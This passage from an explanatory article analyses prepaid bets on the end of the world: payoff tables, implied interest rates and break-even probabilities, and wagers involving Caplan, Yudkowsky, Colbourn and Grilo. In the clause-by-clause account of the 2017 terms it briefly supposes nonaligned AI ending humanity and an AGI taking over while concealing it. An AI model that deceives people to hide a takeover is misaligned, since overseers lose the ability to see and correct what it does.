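# Betting on the end of the world: payment in advance, interest and what such bets reveal

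## Why an ordinary bet on the end of the world cannot work

A bet on the end of the world is a wager between a doom side, which expects humanity, or at least the usefulness of money, to end by a stated date, and a survival side, which expects both to last beyond it. Economists and people worried about artificial intelligence have proposed such wagers since at least 2012, and a few have bet money. As with any bet on a disputed forecast, the appeal is that people who could lose money by being wrong have a reason to think hard about their estimate. But if humanity does go extinct, the doom side cannot collect, because nobody is left to pay or to spend the winnings.

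### How an ordinary bet works

Suppose Ann thinks it will rain on Saturday, Ben thinks it won't, and they agree that the loser will pay the winner $100. The $100 each person risks is a stake. The odds are the ratio between the two stakes, here 1:1, which gamblers call even money. Settlement takes place on Saturday night, when Ann and Ben agree on whether it rained and the loser pays.

Whether Ann should take the bet depends on the probability p that she gives to rain. She wins $100 with probability p and loses $100 with probability 1 − p, so her average gain in dollars is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. This is zero when p is one half, which is therefore the bet's break-even probability. If Ann puts rain at 70% and Ben puts it at 30%, each expects to gain $40 on average. They can't both be right, but both can reasonably like the bet because the break-even probability lies between their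 estimates.

When the stakes are unequal, a party who risks S dollars to win W dollars breaks even if the probability of winning is S / (S + W).

In August 2026, five people bet on whether AI would set off explosive economic growth in the United States. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records their terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other win if that never happens. MacAskill risks $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, so MacAskill's break-even probability is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%. The other pairs bet at the same 4:1 odds, for a total of $60,000 against $240,000.

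Most of the document is about settlement. The five specified which government data series to use, a rule for close calls, a neutral arbiter for disputes, and a clause that AI systems do not count as people in calculating output per person. All of these terms depend on a statistics bureau still publishing figures in early 2034, and on the winners still having some use for money.

### The payoff table

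One person could offer another an even-money bet on the end of the world: "You pay me $100 if the world ends, I pay you $100 if it does not." This bet has the same form as Ann and Ben's, but what the two parties would actually receive is different.

| | Doom side | Survival side |
|---|---|---|
| The world ends by the date | +$100 on paper, $0 in fact | −$100 on paper, $0 in fact |
| The world does not end | −$100 | +$100 |

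iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom*, a short blog post on the problem, has the doom side's position in one line: "+$100 if doom (never happens), else -$100".

The doom side's average gain is now p × 0 − 100(1 − p), which is negative for every probability below 100%. A person who puts the end of the world at 50% expects to lose $50, and a person who puts it at 99% expects to lose $1. Offering longer odds, the usual way to make a bet more attractive, does not help, because it only enlarges a prize that the doom side cannot collect. The survival side could promise a million dollars against the doom side's $100, and the person at 99% would still expect to lose $1. In the formula, W is zero whatever the contract promises, so the break-even probability is S / S, or 100%.

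The survival side's column contains no loss. Someone who is 99% sure that everyone will be dead by the date should still be glad to bet on survival, for an expected gain of $1. Believers and sceptics both want the survival side, and no sensible person wants the doom side, so refusing to bet on doom on these terms is no evidence about what a person believes.

The economist Garett Jones wrote on the economics site Econlib (2012) that prophets of doom think nobody will be able to reward them if events prove them right. They can look forward only to congratulating themselves, and even that is doubtful if the doom they predict is extinction.

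Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds both stakes until settlement, would not solve this problem, because the third party would die along with everyone else. Bettors who distrust each other sometimes use it to protect the winner against a loser who refuses to pay, though the growth bettors chose to rely on honour and reputation instead.

Financial economics has a general version of the same point. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how US government bond yields move when AI companies release new models. (Transformative AI is AI that changes economic growth or human survival on the scale of the industrial revolution or beyond.) They start from the standard formula for the price today of a payment in the future:

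price = E[M × Y]

Here Y is the size of the payment, which may differ from one possible future to another. M, the stochastic discount factor, is how much investors today value a unit of spending in each of those futures. E is the probability-weighted average over all of them. Textbooks usually assume that M is above zero everywhere, since otherwise an investor could get a promise of future money for nothing. Andrews and Farboodi point out that extinction breaks this assumption. Assuming investors do not care about payouts that nobody is alive to receive, M is zero after extinction. Changing the odds changes Y but not M, so even a promise of a million dollars on the day after extinction is worth nothing today.

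Trading the simple bet on an exchange with thousands of bettors does not make it work. Andrews and Farboodi show that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about the futures in which M is above zero. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if humanity has died out, and a bond pays $1 in 2040 regardless. The contract's price will be zero relative to the bond's, whether investors put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 90%.

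### Three meanings of "the end"

People who talk about betting on the end of the world do not always have the same end in mind.

By "the end of the world", some people mean human extinction, which is no longer only a fringe worry. In the October 2026 prospectus for its share sale, the AI company Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Nolan also reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who believes the 25% figure should accept any odds better than 3:1 in an ordinary bet. In a bet on extinction, the same person would expect to lose $75 of a $100 stake at any odds, because they could not collect if they won.

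Others mean a collapse that people survive but in which no one can settle contracts, because the banks are gone, the courts are closed and the currency is worthless. The payment can fail well before that point. An insurance policy is a bet that pays when something bad happens, and it fails if the same event ruins the insurer. Anthropic also told investors, according to Nolan, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

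The payoff table applies only to extremes in which the payment itself fails. Andrews and Farboodi separate these from the disasters that economists more often study, in which people become much poorer but some assets still pay. A safe payment can be worth more than usual in such a disaster, because its owner needs it more. Someone who expects a terrible depression with working courts can make an ordinary bet on it, and might find it a very good one.

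In the third, happier meaning, machines produce so much that money no longer matters. In June 2026, as SpaceX's stock-market listing made him the world's first trillionaire, Elon Musk said that money "will stop being relevant at some point in the future" (Rogelberg 2026, *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*). He expects robots to turn out goods and services faster than the money supply grows, so that prices fall and people eventually don't need currency. The economists in Rogelberg's article doubt that the change will come so widely or so fast. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes a similar idea from the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm, as it stood in September 2025. The agreement included a warning to investors that nobody can be sure what money will be for in a "post-AGI world". AGI is artificial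 general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

Extinction and abundance could hardly be less alike for the people involved. For a bettor they are close to identical. iter.ca uses the word "doom" for both on the ground that money is useless either way, and Andrews and Farboodi likewise say that M could be zero in a world of unlimited consumption as well as in an empty one. Going through the same $100 bet case by case gives this:

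| What has happened by the date | What becomes of the $100 | Value to the doom side | Value to the survival side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody pays and nobody collects | $0 | $0 |
| Collapse | The survival side owes it, but cannot pay or need not | About $0 | About $0 |
| Abundance | The survival side pays in full | Next to nothing | Costs next to nothing |
| None of these | The doom side pays in full | −$100 | +$100 |

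The match isn't perfect. It is weakest for collapse, since two neighbours who trusted each other could agree to settle in tinned food. Abundance leaves everybody alive and the courts working, so the two sides could dispute what the contract meant by "the end". If it meant only extinction, the survival side has won, and the doom side owes a sum that neither of them cares about. But none of this gives the doom side a prize worth having, and in the fourth case it still loses $100.

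### Paying the doom side first

The usual remedy is for the survival side to pay the doom side when they make the bet (the prepayment), and for the doom side to pay back a larger sum (the repayment) if people are still there after the agreed date. The economist Bryan Caplan (2026) sums this up in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* as "The optimist prepays the pessimist". In the best-known case, announced in Caplan (2017), he gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

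Prepayment lets the person betting on doom gain from the bet, because the money arrives while it can still be spent. It also makes the bet last for years, with one payment due at each end, so several things matter that Ann and Ben could ignore in a bet that ran from Tuesday to Saturday.

When a bet is paid in advance, part of the repayment is interest for waiting. The real interest rate is the yearly return on lending after inflation, so a loan at 5% in a year when prices rise by 2% has a real rate of about 3%. Caplan calculated that a real rate of 5.5% would have turned $100 into $200, adjusted for inflation, by 2030 without any bet. It remains to work out what probability of the end the terms imply once that interest is removed, and whether the bet is anything more than a loan.

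Inflation matters too, since a repayment of $200 would buy only a third as much if prices had tripled. Inflation indexing ties a sum to a price index so that it keeps its buying power. The parties to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* indexed all their stakes to US consumer prices. If Moll loses and those prices have risen 20% by settlement, Moll will owe $48,000 instead of $40,000.

Another problem is default risk, the chance that the party who owes money will not pay it. It matters more here than in most deals because a person who expects no future has little reason to save for one. In the Econlib post, Jones guessed that a doom side who takes $1 now and repays in twelve years might have to promise $2 with collateral (property the other party can seize) and maybe $4 without it. Doubling the promise makes sense if the survival side thinks an unsecured debtor has a 50% chance of paying nothing,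 because the expected repayment is then $2.

The marginal utility of money is how much good one more dollar does its owner. If well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, as is commonly assumed, an extra $100 does ten times as much good for someone who lives on $20,000 a year as for someone who lives on $200,000. After extinction it does no good, which is why the payoff table shows a zero. Prepayment gives the doom side its winnings while money is still useful, but how useful depends on what the doom side wants to buy and how long it has to buy it. So it is not obvious who gains from these contracts, or whether both parties can. It is also unclear what a bystander should conclude when somebody accepts $100 today in return for a debt due in 2030, since that person may be convinced that the world is about to end or may simply want the money now.

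## Contracts that pay the doom side first

In August 2007, almost ten years before his bet with Caplan, Yudkowsky proposed paying the doom side first. He had just seen another online poll on the date of the Singularity (roughly, the moment when machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence). He thought the poll was worthless and wondered whether a betting market might do slightly better. He suggested betting on whether the money in the bet would lose all value by a given date.

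In his example, one person thinks gold will become worthless in April 2020, and another thinks it will hold its value until 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. The first person then pays back two ounces a year until 2030. Counting ten payments each way, the first person ends up ten ounces ahead if gold becomes worthless in 2020 and ten ounces behind if it lasts until 2030. If it becomes worthless in 2025, they come out even.

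The bettors don't have to agree on what will make gold worthless. Yudkowsky counted both a happy AI transition and a fatal one, and suggested asking the participants which they had in mind. Using gold also avoids the need for a price index. But one reader objected that nobody knows enough about the world after a Singularity to be sure that gold would be worthless rather than extremely valuable. Nobody seems to have signed the gold contract. The economist Robin Hanson argued that such a market would mostly reproduce ordinary interest rates, and Yudkowsky eventually agreed.

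### Small bets and an "uninsurance policy"

In 2008, Yudkowsky took the doom side of a bet with a commenter called Unknown, who had predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without trying to make it safe for humans, and that the world would carry on. *Bets Registry* (gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues), a record of wagers among members of the forum LessWrong, lists the terms. Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky owes Unknown $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction turns out to be right.

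This bet has no deadline. Yudkowsky keeps the $10 if such an AI kills everyone, and also if nobody ever builds one. Other readers asked what would count as superintelligence and how long the world had to last afterwards. Unknown answered that the AI should be clearly more intelligent than any human, and that a week would be long enough.

In the registry's second bet of this kind, made in 2012, a user called MixedNuts paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe $200, again adjusted for inflation, if the Earth in 2112 is still much as it is now, with disease, old age, work and natural birth, and if most people have not become uploads (minds copied into computers). The repayment is due when both parties are available, which MixedNuts said might happen through being thawed out.

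In a September 2012 Econlib post, the economist Garett Jones proposed a version of the bet that he called an "uninsurance policy". The person who expects doom collects a single premium at the start, as an insurer would, and makes one payment later only if things turn out fine. Jones saw no reason why the insurance industry couldn't handle this, since Lloyd's of London already sells policies that pay out when a golfer hits a hole in one.

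Jones's test was financial. His doom side expects US government bonds to be worthless in a dozen years, which could happen even if humanity survived. His figures of $2 or $4 for each dollar were only illustrations, and he named no actual bettors. In a comment, gwern said the idea was much the same as Yudkowsky's and suspected it might be older than either, "possibly even just economics folklore".

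### The 2017 terms, clause by clause

Caplan sent Yudkowsky the $100 by PayPal in January 2017. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which Caplan published in full. Most of them deal with what would count as the end of the world.

The bet took effect only if Yudkowsky received the $100 before 1 February 2017. He owes the $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, unless "nonaligned AI" has ended the world before 1 January 2030 GMT. Nonaligned AI is, roughly, AI whose makers failed to match its goals to human ones.

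The bet relies on a government price index for thirteen years. If the index disappeared, changed, or had "gone totally bogus under the Trump administration", the two would agree on another index or ask a third party to settle the sum. The aim was for Caplan to get back twice what he had paid, without a quirk in the statistics making the amount ludicrously small or large. The terms don't specify how soon after midnight Yudkowsky has to pay. Ted Sanders, one of Caplan's readers, thought the most important question was whether the two men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it.

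**The test of survival.** The world has not ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". The word "biological" means that a planet inhabited only by uploads would not count as survival. The test avoids an argument over how ruined the world must be to count as ended, and it strongly favors Caplan. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people, and Yudkowsky would still owe $200. He would also owe it if AI had made extinction unavoidable but had not yet killed everyone by New Year's Day.

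Yudkowsky wins only if no people are left on Earth and AGI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" to things of little human value. The endowment is everything that people and their descendants might reach and use, including other stars. The second condition means that he doesn't win if everyone has moved off the planet or chosen to become an upload and is thriving. In unclear cases a third party decides, giving most weight to what has happened to those resources, because Yudkowsky says that is what he cares about. But if even one person who is not an upload is still alive on Earth, Caplan wins regardless of what has happened to the resources.

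**Deliberate human control.** Caplan wins if a particular person wanted to end the world in a particular way, controlled an AGI, and used it to do so. In that case the AI would have done what its user intended, which is not the failure Yudkowsky predicts. To keep this exception narrow, he added that Caplan does not win if somebody merely thought it was a great idea to build an AGI and turn it loose.

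**Simulation and deception.** Under the terms, the world has not ended if it appears not to have ended. Without this rule, the doom side would always have an excuse not to pay, because nobody could disprove a claim that the end was hidden. Even if everyone seemed to be alive on 1 January 2030 and nobody definitely knew of any AGI, someone could argue that the world ended in 2028 and that what people now see is a computer simulation, or that an AGI has taken over and is concealing it.

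**Heirs.** A commenter on Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that a personal bet on extinction by 2040 is really a bet on extinction or the bettor's own death. Caplan and Yudkowsky dealt with this by letting Caplan's heirs collect if he dies and requiring Yudkowsky's main heir to pay if Yudkowsky dies, provided that heir inherited more than $200 of value from him. The limit protects an heir who inherits almost nothing from owing money. The terms don't adjust it for inflation, though, so after thirteen years an heir who inherited $210 could owe more than that.

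The last clause required Caplan to mention in the announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

### Why the cause makes no difference to Caplan's money

Yudkowsky bet only on nonaligned AI. Caplan wrote that he would have been happy to give the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect his winnings after any of them. Going through the cases shows why:

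| Situation on 1 January 2030 | Winner under the terms | What Caplan can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Nonaligned AI has killed everyone | Yudkowsky | Nothing |
| Somebody has deliberately used AI to kill everyone | Caplan | Nothing |
| An asteroid has killed everyone | Caplan | Nothing |
| A few million people survive a catastrophe | Caplan | $200, indexed, if anyone can still pay it |
| Life goes on | Caplan | $200, indexed |

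A bet on all causes would make Yudkowsky the winner in the second and third rows, but neither man would gain or lose any money from the change. Caplan would still receive nothing in those rows, and Yudkowsky would be dead, with no one left to collect the $200 from him. The exception would be if some people had left Earth alive, since someone living elsewhere might still be able to pay.

### Ten thousand euros for PauseAI

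The next contract was about a hundred times larger. Greg Colbourn, an investor worried about AI, had spent nearly a year on the social network X offering bets of up to $250,000, in which he would take the money now and pay back double in five years. He had found one taker, for about $30.

Vasco Grilo, a donor who had once given mostly to AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare, then approached Greg Colbourn. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*).

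Grilo sent €10,000 directly to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for the rise in US consumer prices between April 2024 and December 2027. If prices rose 12%, the payment would be €22,400. Because the debt is in euros but follows American prices, Grilo would lose some buying power if European prices rose faster.

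These terms define settlement more precisely than Caplan's, specifying the price series, the two months to compare and the month of payment. In December 2027 Grilo will decide whether to take the repayment himself or have it sent to an organisation. If he has died, it goes to the last organisation he named, which was The Humane League, an animal charity, when he published the terms on 4 June 2024. PauseAI has €10,000 to spend from 2024, and unless the world ends, about twice as much will probably go to helping farmed chickens in 2028.

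The title of Grilo's post is about AI killing everyone, but the condition for repayment does not specify a cause. Colbourn told readers that he would have been more comfortable with five years but accepted a shorter period to get the first bet of its kind made.

### A gift deed and a second Caplan bet

In March 2025 Colbourn made a similar arrangement with a forum user called bruce, this time as gifts. According to *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025), bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, the charity Colbourn had chosen. Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each gift only if more than one billion biological humans are alive when it falls due. The main reason for using a deed was the hope that it would be easier to enforce in court than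 a bet.

The two instalments total $7,500, one and a half times the donation, compared with twice the prepayment in the deals with Caplan and Grilo. Splitting the repayment also means that if Colbourn missed the July 2026 payment, bruce would know a year and a half before the larger sum was due. Neither of them appears to have said publicly whether Colbourn made the July payment.

On 21 April, Caplan (2026) announced in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, that he had made a bet with Colbourn. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The other terms are the same as in Caplan's 2017 bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until then, although Colbourn had said in 2024 that he had been trying to interest Caplan, "to no avail". Because the deadline stayed the same, Caplan would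 double his money in less than four years instead of thirteen if he wins. He thought this a much better deal for himself, but argued that believers in AI doom should think the bet had improved for them too, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

This seems to be the newest prepaid bet that anyone has announced. Leaving out the $30 bet on X, the contracts compare as follows:

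| Date and parties (survival side first) | Prepayment | Repayment | Deadline | Test of survival | Who received the prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Unknown and Yudkowsky | $10 | $1,000, indexed | None | The world outlasts a superintelligent AI built without attention to safety | Yudkowsky |
| 2012, MixedNuts and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200, indexed | 2112 | Earth much as now, most people not uploads, disease, old age, work and natural birth still exist | Yudkowsky |
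| January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200, indexed | 1 January 2030 | Any biological humans on the Earth's surface | Yudkowsky |
| June 2024, Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000, indexed | End of 2027 | Colbourn or an heir alive | PauseAI |
| March 2025, bruce and Colbourn | $5,000 | $3,125 and $4,375, indexed | July 2026 and January 2028 | More than one billion biological humans | PauseAI US |
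| April 2026, Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500, indexed | 1 January 2030 | Any biological humans on the Earth's surface | Colbourn |

Only two people, Yudkowsky and Colbourn, have taken the doom side in these six contracts.

### Choosing a test for "the world has ended"

Colbourn's three contracts could give different results after the same catastrophe. Suppose something kills most of humanity in December 2027 and leaves 500 million people alive. He owes bruce nothing in January 2028, because the population is below a billion. He owes Grilo in full if he or an heir is among the survivors. He will owe Caplan in 2030 if anybody is still alive.

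Each test has a weakness. If any survivor counts as survival, the outcome is easy to check, but the survival side can win in a ruined world where it may be impossible to collect the winnings. Under the one-billion threshold, the doom side owes nothing if the population falls below a billion, even though a world that size might still be able to enforce the debt. The world had only about a billion people in the early 1800s, and it had working courts and banks. Nick Laing, one of bruce's readers, was willing to raise the threshold to five billion but doubted that it would make much difference, because a disaster that cut the population to five billion would probably cut it to one billion.

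Grilo's test is closest to the practical question of whether anyone is left to pay him, but the debt would also disappear if Colbourn and all his heirs died of something that left the rest of the world unharmed. MixedNuts chose a description of ordinary life, which would also be false in a paradise. If AI had abolished disease and work by 2112, MixedNuts would lose the bet, and said in advance that this would be a happy way to lose.

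No list of conditions will cover everything. Fox worried about futures strange enough to change the bettors themselves, for instance by copying their minds thousands of times, which would make it hard to say who owed what to whom. Fox and Hanson have a bet, with no prepayment, on whether the first AI to dominate humans will be based on copies of human brains. They agreed to call it off if its terms no longer make much sense by then. In a prepaid bet, the two sides would also need to agree on who keeps the prepayment if the bet is called off.

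A bet can also depend on economic output. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's wager with Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, the world's real output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Caplan is also the judge, and has promised to count production that official figures might miss, such as the output of factories run by AI in outer space. Nobody pays in advance. If output halved, the world would be in terrible trouble, but billions of people could still be alive, and Caplan could be among them to pay Karnofsky.

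## What probability the terms imply

In four of the six contracts, the doom side owes twice what it received. If the repayment were due the next morning, those terms would imply a 50% chance of doom, since a person who receives $100 and then has an even chance of owing $200 comes out level on average. Over several years, part of the second $100 is ordinary interest and only the rest reflects the chance that the world will end, so the implied probability is below 50%. Jones explained in his Econlib post that a doom side that turns out to be wrong owes the normal return on the money plus a little extra.

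### The doom side's condition

A is the prepayment and B is the repayment, due in T years. B is in today's prices because the contracts index it to inflation. The doom side thinks there is a probability p that the world will end before then and cancel the debt. They can borrow or save at a real interest rate r, which differs from person to person.

To compare the two payments, put both in the money of the later date. Receiving A today is as good as receiving A(1 + r)^T after T years, so at 2% a year, $100 now is worth about $129 in thirteen years. The doom side repays B only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected repayment is (1 − p)B. The bet is worth taking if

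A(1 + r)^T > (1 − p)B

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (A/B)(1 + r)^T.

The right-hand side is the doom side's break-even probability. It falls as the interest rate rises or the wait gets longer, because interest then accounts for more of the repayment.

The formula assumes that the person betting on doom spends the prepayment before the world ends. Someone who left the $100 in a savings account would gain nothing by winning, because the only event that cancels the debt would also make the account worthless.

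### The survival side's condition

The survival side gives up A now, and would otherwise have invested it until the same date. If the world ends, that investment is worth nothing and so is the promise of repayment, so the survival side is no worse off for having bet. If the world survives, the investment would have grown to A(1 + r)^T, while the bet returns B unless the doom side defaults. With a default probability of d, the survival side should accept if

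(1 − d)B > A(1 + r)^T

or, rearranged,

d < 1 − (A/B)(1 + r)^T.

The probability of the end drops out, for the same reason as when Andrews and Farboodi compare two assets that pay on the same date. The right side is now the doom side's break-even probability. If both parties use the same interest rate and the doom side needs the probability of the end to be at least 40% to break even, the survival side comes out ahead as long as the chance of default is below 40%.

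This assumes that the survival side would otherwise have saved the money. A person who would have spent it straight away loses what it would have bought if the world ends. Their condition is (1 − p)(1 − d)B > A(1 + r)^T, which includes p again. The difference is too small to matter for Grilo, who puts extinction at one in ten million a year, but it matters a good deal for a survival side who thinks there is a 20% chance of the end.

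### Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky

The 2017 bet ran for about 12.96 years from its announcement, with a prepayment of $100 and a repayment of $200. At different real interest rates, the doom side's formula gives these results:

| Real interest rate | What $100 becomes by 1 January 2030 | Break-even probability of the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% |
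| 4% | $166 | 17% |
| 5% | $188 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

At 6% interest, the break-even probability is negative. Yudkowsky would gain from the bet even if he were certain the world would last, because the $100 would grow to $213 and he would owe only $200.

This is why Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. His own estimate of p doesn't affect whether he gains, so an investment that does better than the bet is one of the few things that can hurt him. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, though still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Default could also hurt him, but his post doesn't mention it. A commenter called Sam raised it and suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was related to how firmly he believed in the danger.

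The row of the table that applies to Caplan depends on what else he would have done with the $100. Two days after he announced the bet, the US government sold ten-year inflation-indexed bonds at a real yield of 0.436%, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2017). At that rate, $100 would have grown to about $106 by 2030, so Caplan would do better with the bet than with the bonds if he had a 53% chance of being repaid. Global stocks have historically returned about 5% a year after inflation. To match that return, he would need a 94% chance of being repaid, and the bet looks like a fairly ordinary investment.

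Another reader, blink, asked Caplan what present value he placed on the bet. The formula is (1 − d)B / (1 + r)^T − A. With no risk of default, the bet was worth about $89 to Caplan at the bond yield and about $6 at the stock return. With a 2% discount rate and a 10% chance of default, it was worth about $39.

Real yields have risen a lot since then. The ten-year yield averaged 2.64% in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and reached 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is still only a little over half of 5.5%. A late rise would also make little difference to Caplan, because the comparison depends on the average over all thirteen years. If he could have earned 1% a year for the first ten, the $100 would have grown to about $110, and it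 would then have to earn about 22% a year for the remaining three to reach $200 by 2030.

### Doubling the money in less than four years

Any prepaid contract has an implied interest rate, the yearly return the survival side earns if the world survives and the doom side pays. If the survival side pays A up front and is due a single repayment of B after T years, the rate is (B/A)^(1/T) − 1. Doubling over 12.96 years gives 5.5%. iter.ca calculates 7.18% for doubling over ten years. MixedNuts, who will wait a century for Yudkowsky to double $100, would earn 0.7% a year.

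Grilo's 2024 bet with Colbourn doubles the money in 3.67 years if Colbourn pays in full, for an implied real rate of 20.8% a year. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo explains that he keeps his investments in a fund of global stocks and assumed they would earn the historical 5% a year after inflation. That would multiply the money by 1.20 over the same period, so Grilo needed only 1.20 / 2, or 60%, of the repayment to match the fund.

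He put the probability at about 90%, and from this he estimated that the bet would add €8,000 to his donations (90% of €20,000, less the €10,000 he had paid). This estimate leaves out the growth he gave up, since the €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 in his stock fund. Counting that growth, as he did when working out the 60%, lowers the expected gain to about €6,000.

Grilo's 60% implies that, at a 5% real rate, Colbourn breaks even if he thinks there is a 40% chance that he will never have to repay. In the comments, Grilo described Colbourn's position without interest, as €10,000 now minus a 50% chance of losing €20,000, which comes to zero. He added that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so Colbourn should expect a small loss. If the probability of extinction by then were 45%, that loss would be €1,000, but with interest at 5% Colbourn would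 expect to gain about €800 in today's money. Both calculations are reasonable, so whether Colbourn made a good bet by his own estimate depends on whether interest is included.

The 2025 deed takes more work, because Colbourn promised two payments on different dates. The first is due about 1.3 years after the donation and the second about 2.8 years after it, so the implied rate i is the one that solves

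5,000 = 3,125 / (1 + i)^1.3 + 4,375 / (1 + i)^2.8.

Discounted at 21% a year, the first payment is worth $2,439 today and the second $2,566, a total of $5,005, so the yearly return is very slightly above 21%. That is almost identical to the return in Grilo's bet. bruce described the implied odds as less favourable than Grilo's, and the total repayment is a smaller multiple of the prepayment, but some of the money comes back much sooner.

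The break-even probability depends on when the end might come, because an end before July 2026 would cancel both payments and a later one would cancel only the second. At a 5% real interest rate, Colbourn would break even at a 26% chance of the end if all the risk came before the first payment, and at 46% if it all came between the two payments. If the risk were the same every year, he would break even at a 33% chance of the end by January 2028.

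Caplan's 2026 bet with Colbourn doubles $250 in about 3.7 years, an implied rate of 20.6% a year. At a 5% real rate, the break-even probability that the world ends is 40%.

### What the deadline does to the same ratio

Contracts of different lengths are easier to compare if the break-even probability is converted into a yearly risk. Suppose the chance of the end is the same h in every year. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − h)^T. At break-even this equals (A/B)(1 + r)^T, and taking the T-th root of both sides gives

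1 − h = (1 + r) / (1 + i)

where i is the implied rate. For Grilo's bet at a 5% real rate, this is 1.05 / 1.208, or about 0.87, so Colbourn breaks even at a risk of 13% a year. After 3.67 years at that risk, the chance that the world is still there is 60%, which matches the 40% break-even probability.

| Contract | Years to repayment | Implied real rate | Break-even probability at r = 5% | The same as a constant yearly risk |
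|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky | 12.96 | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 2024, Grilo and Colbourn | 3.67 | 20.8% | 40% | 13% |
| 2025, bruce and Colbourn | 1.3 and 2.8 | 21% | 33% by January 2028, at constant risk | 13% |
| 2026, Caplan and Colbourn | About 3.7 | 20.6% | 40% | 13% |

Both of Caplan's bets double the money by 1 January 2030. At a 5% real interest rate, Yudkowsky needed to believe in a yearly risk of about one in 200, while Colbourn needs to believe in one of about one in eight, because the money in his bet has less time to earn interest. Of the extra $100 that Yudkowsky promised, about $88 is interest the money would have earned anyway, which leaves $12 to compensate for the risk that the world ends. Of the extra $250 that Colbourn promised, only about $50 is interest.

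Caplan's view that the later bet should look better to believers in AI doom is true only for someone whose estimate rose enough between the two. At a 5% real interest rate, a person who put the chance of the world ending before 2030 at 10% in 2017 would have expected to gain from the first bet, but if they had raised that estimate to 30% by 2026, they would expect to lose from the second. The break-even probability rises much less between the bets if interest rates are low. At 2%, it goes from 35% to 46%. At zero, it stays at 50%, though the second bet leaves under four years for the world to end instead of thirteen.

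### Why "2 to 1" is not a forecast

Prediction markets have a version of the same problem. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and newspapers often report the price as the probability. Gebele and Matthes (2026) argue in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that the price is the probability multiplied by a discount for having money tied up until the contract settles. On the exchange Polymarket, a contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025 traded at around 96 cents for months. Even someone certain that he would not return might have refused to pay more, because a buyer at 96 cents had to tie up the money for most of a year to earn 4.2%. The price therefore need not mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

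Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from contracts whose outcome was already close to certain. Such contracts trade further below $1 the longer they have to run, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that pattern.

The terms of a prepaid bet on the end of the world imply a probability that the world survives. Caplan paid 50 cents for each dollar he would receive in 2030 if the world survived. At a 5% real interest rate, a dollar certain to arrive in 12.96 years is worth 53 cents today. Dividing 50 by 53 gives a survival probability of 94%, whereas ignoring interest would give 50%.

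That 94% corresponds to a 6% probability of the end, the lowest at which a doom side using that interest rate should agree to the terms, so even this figure isn't anyone's forecast. Yudkowsky could have accepted whether he believed the probability was 7% or 97%. We can't infer anything about p from Caplan's acceptance, because his condition for accepting doesn't include it.

### How two people who agree can still bet

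Ann and Ben both had reason to bet only because they disagreed about the chance of rain. With a prepaid bet, two people can both have reason to bet even if they agree on the probability.

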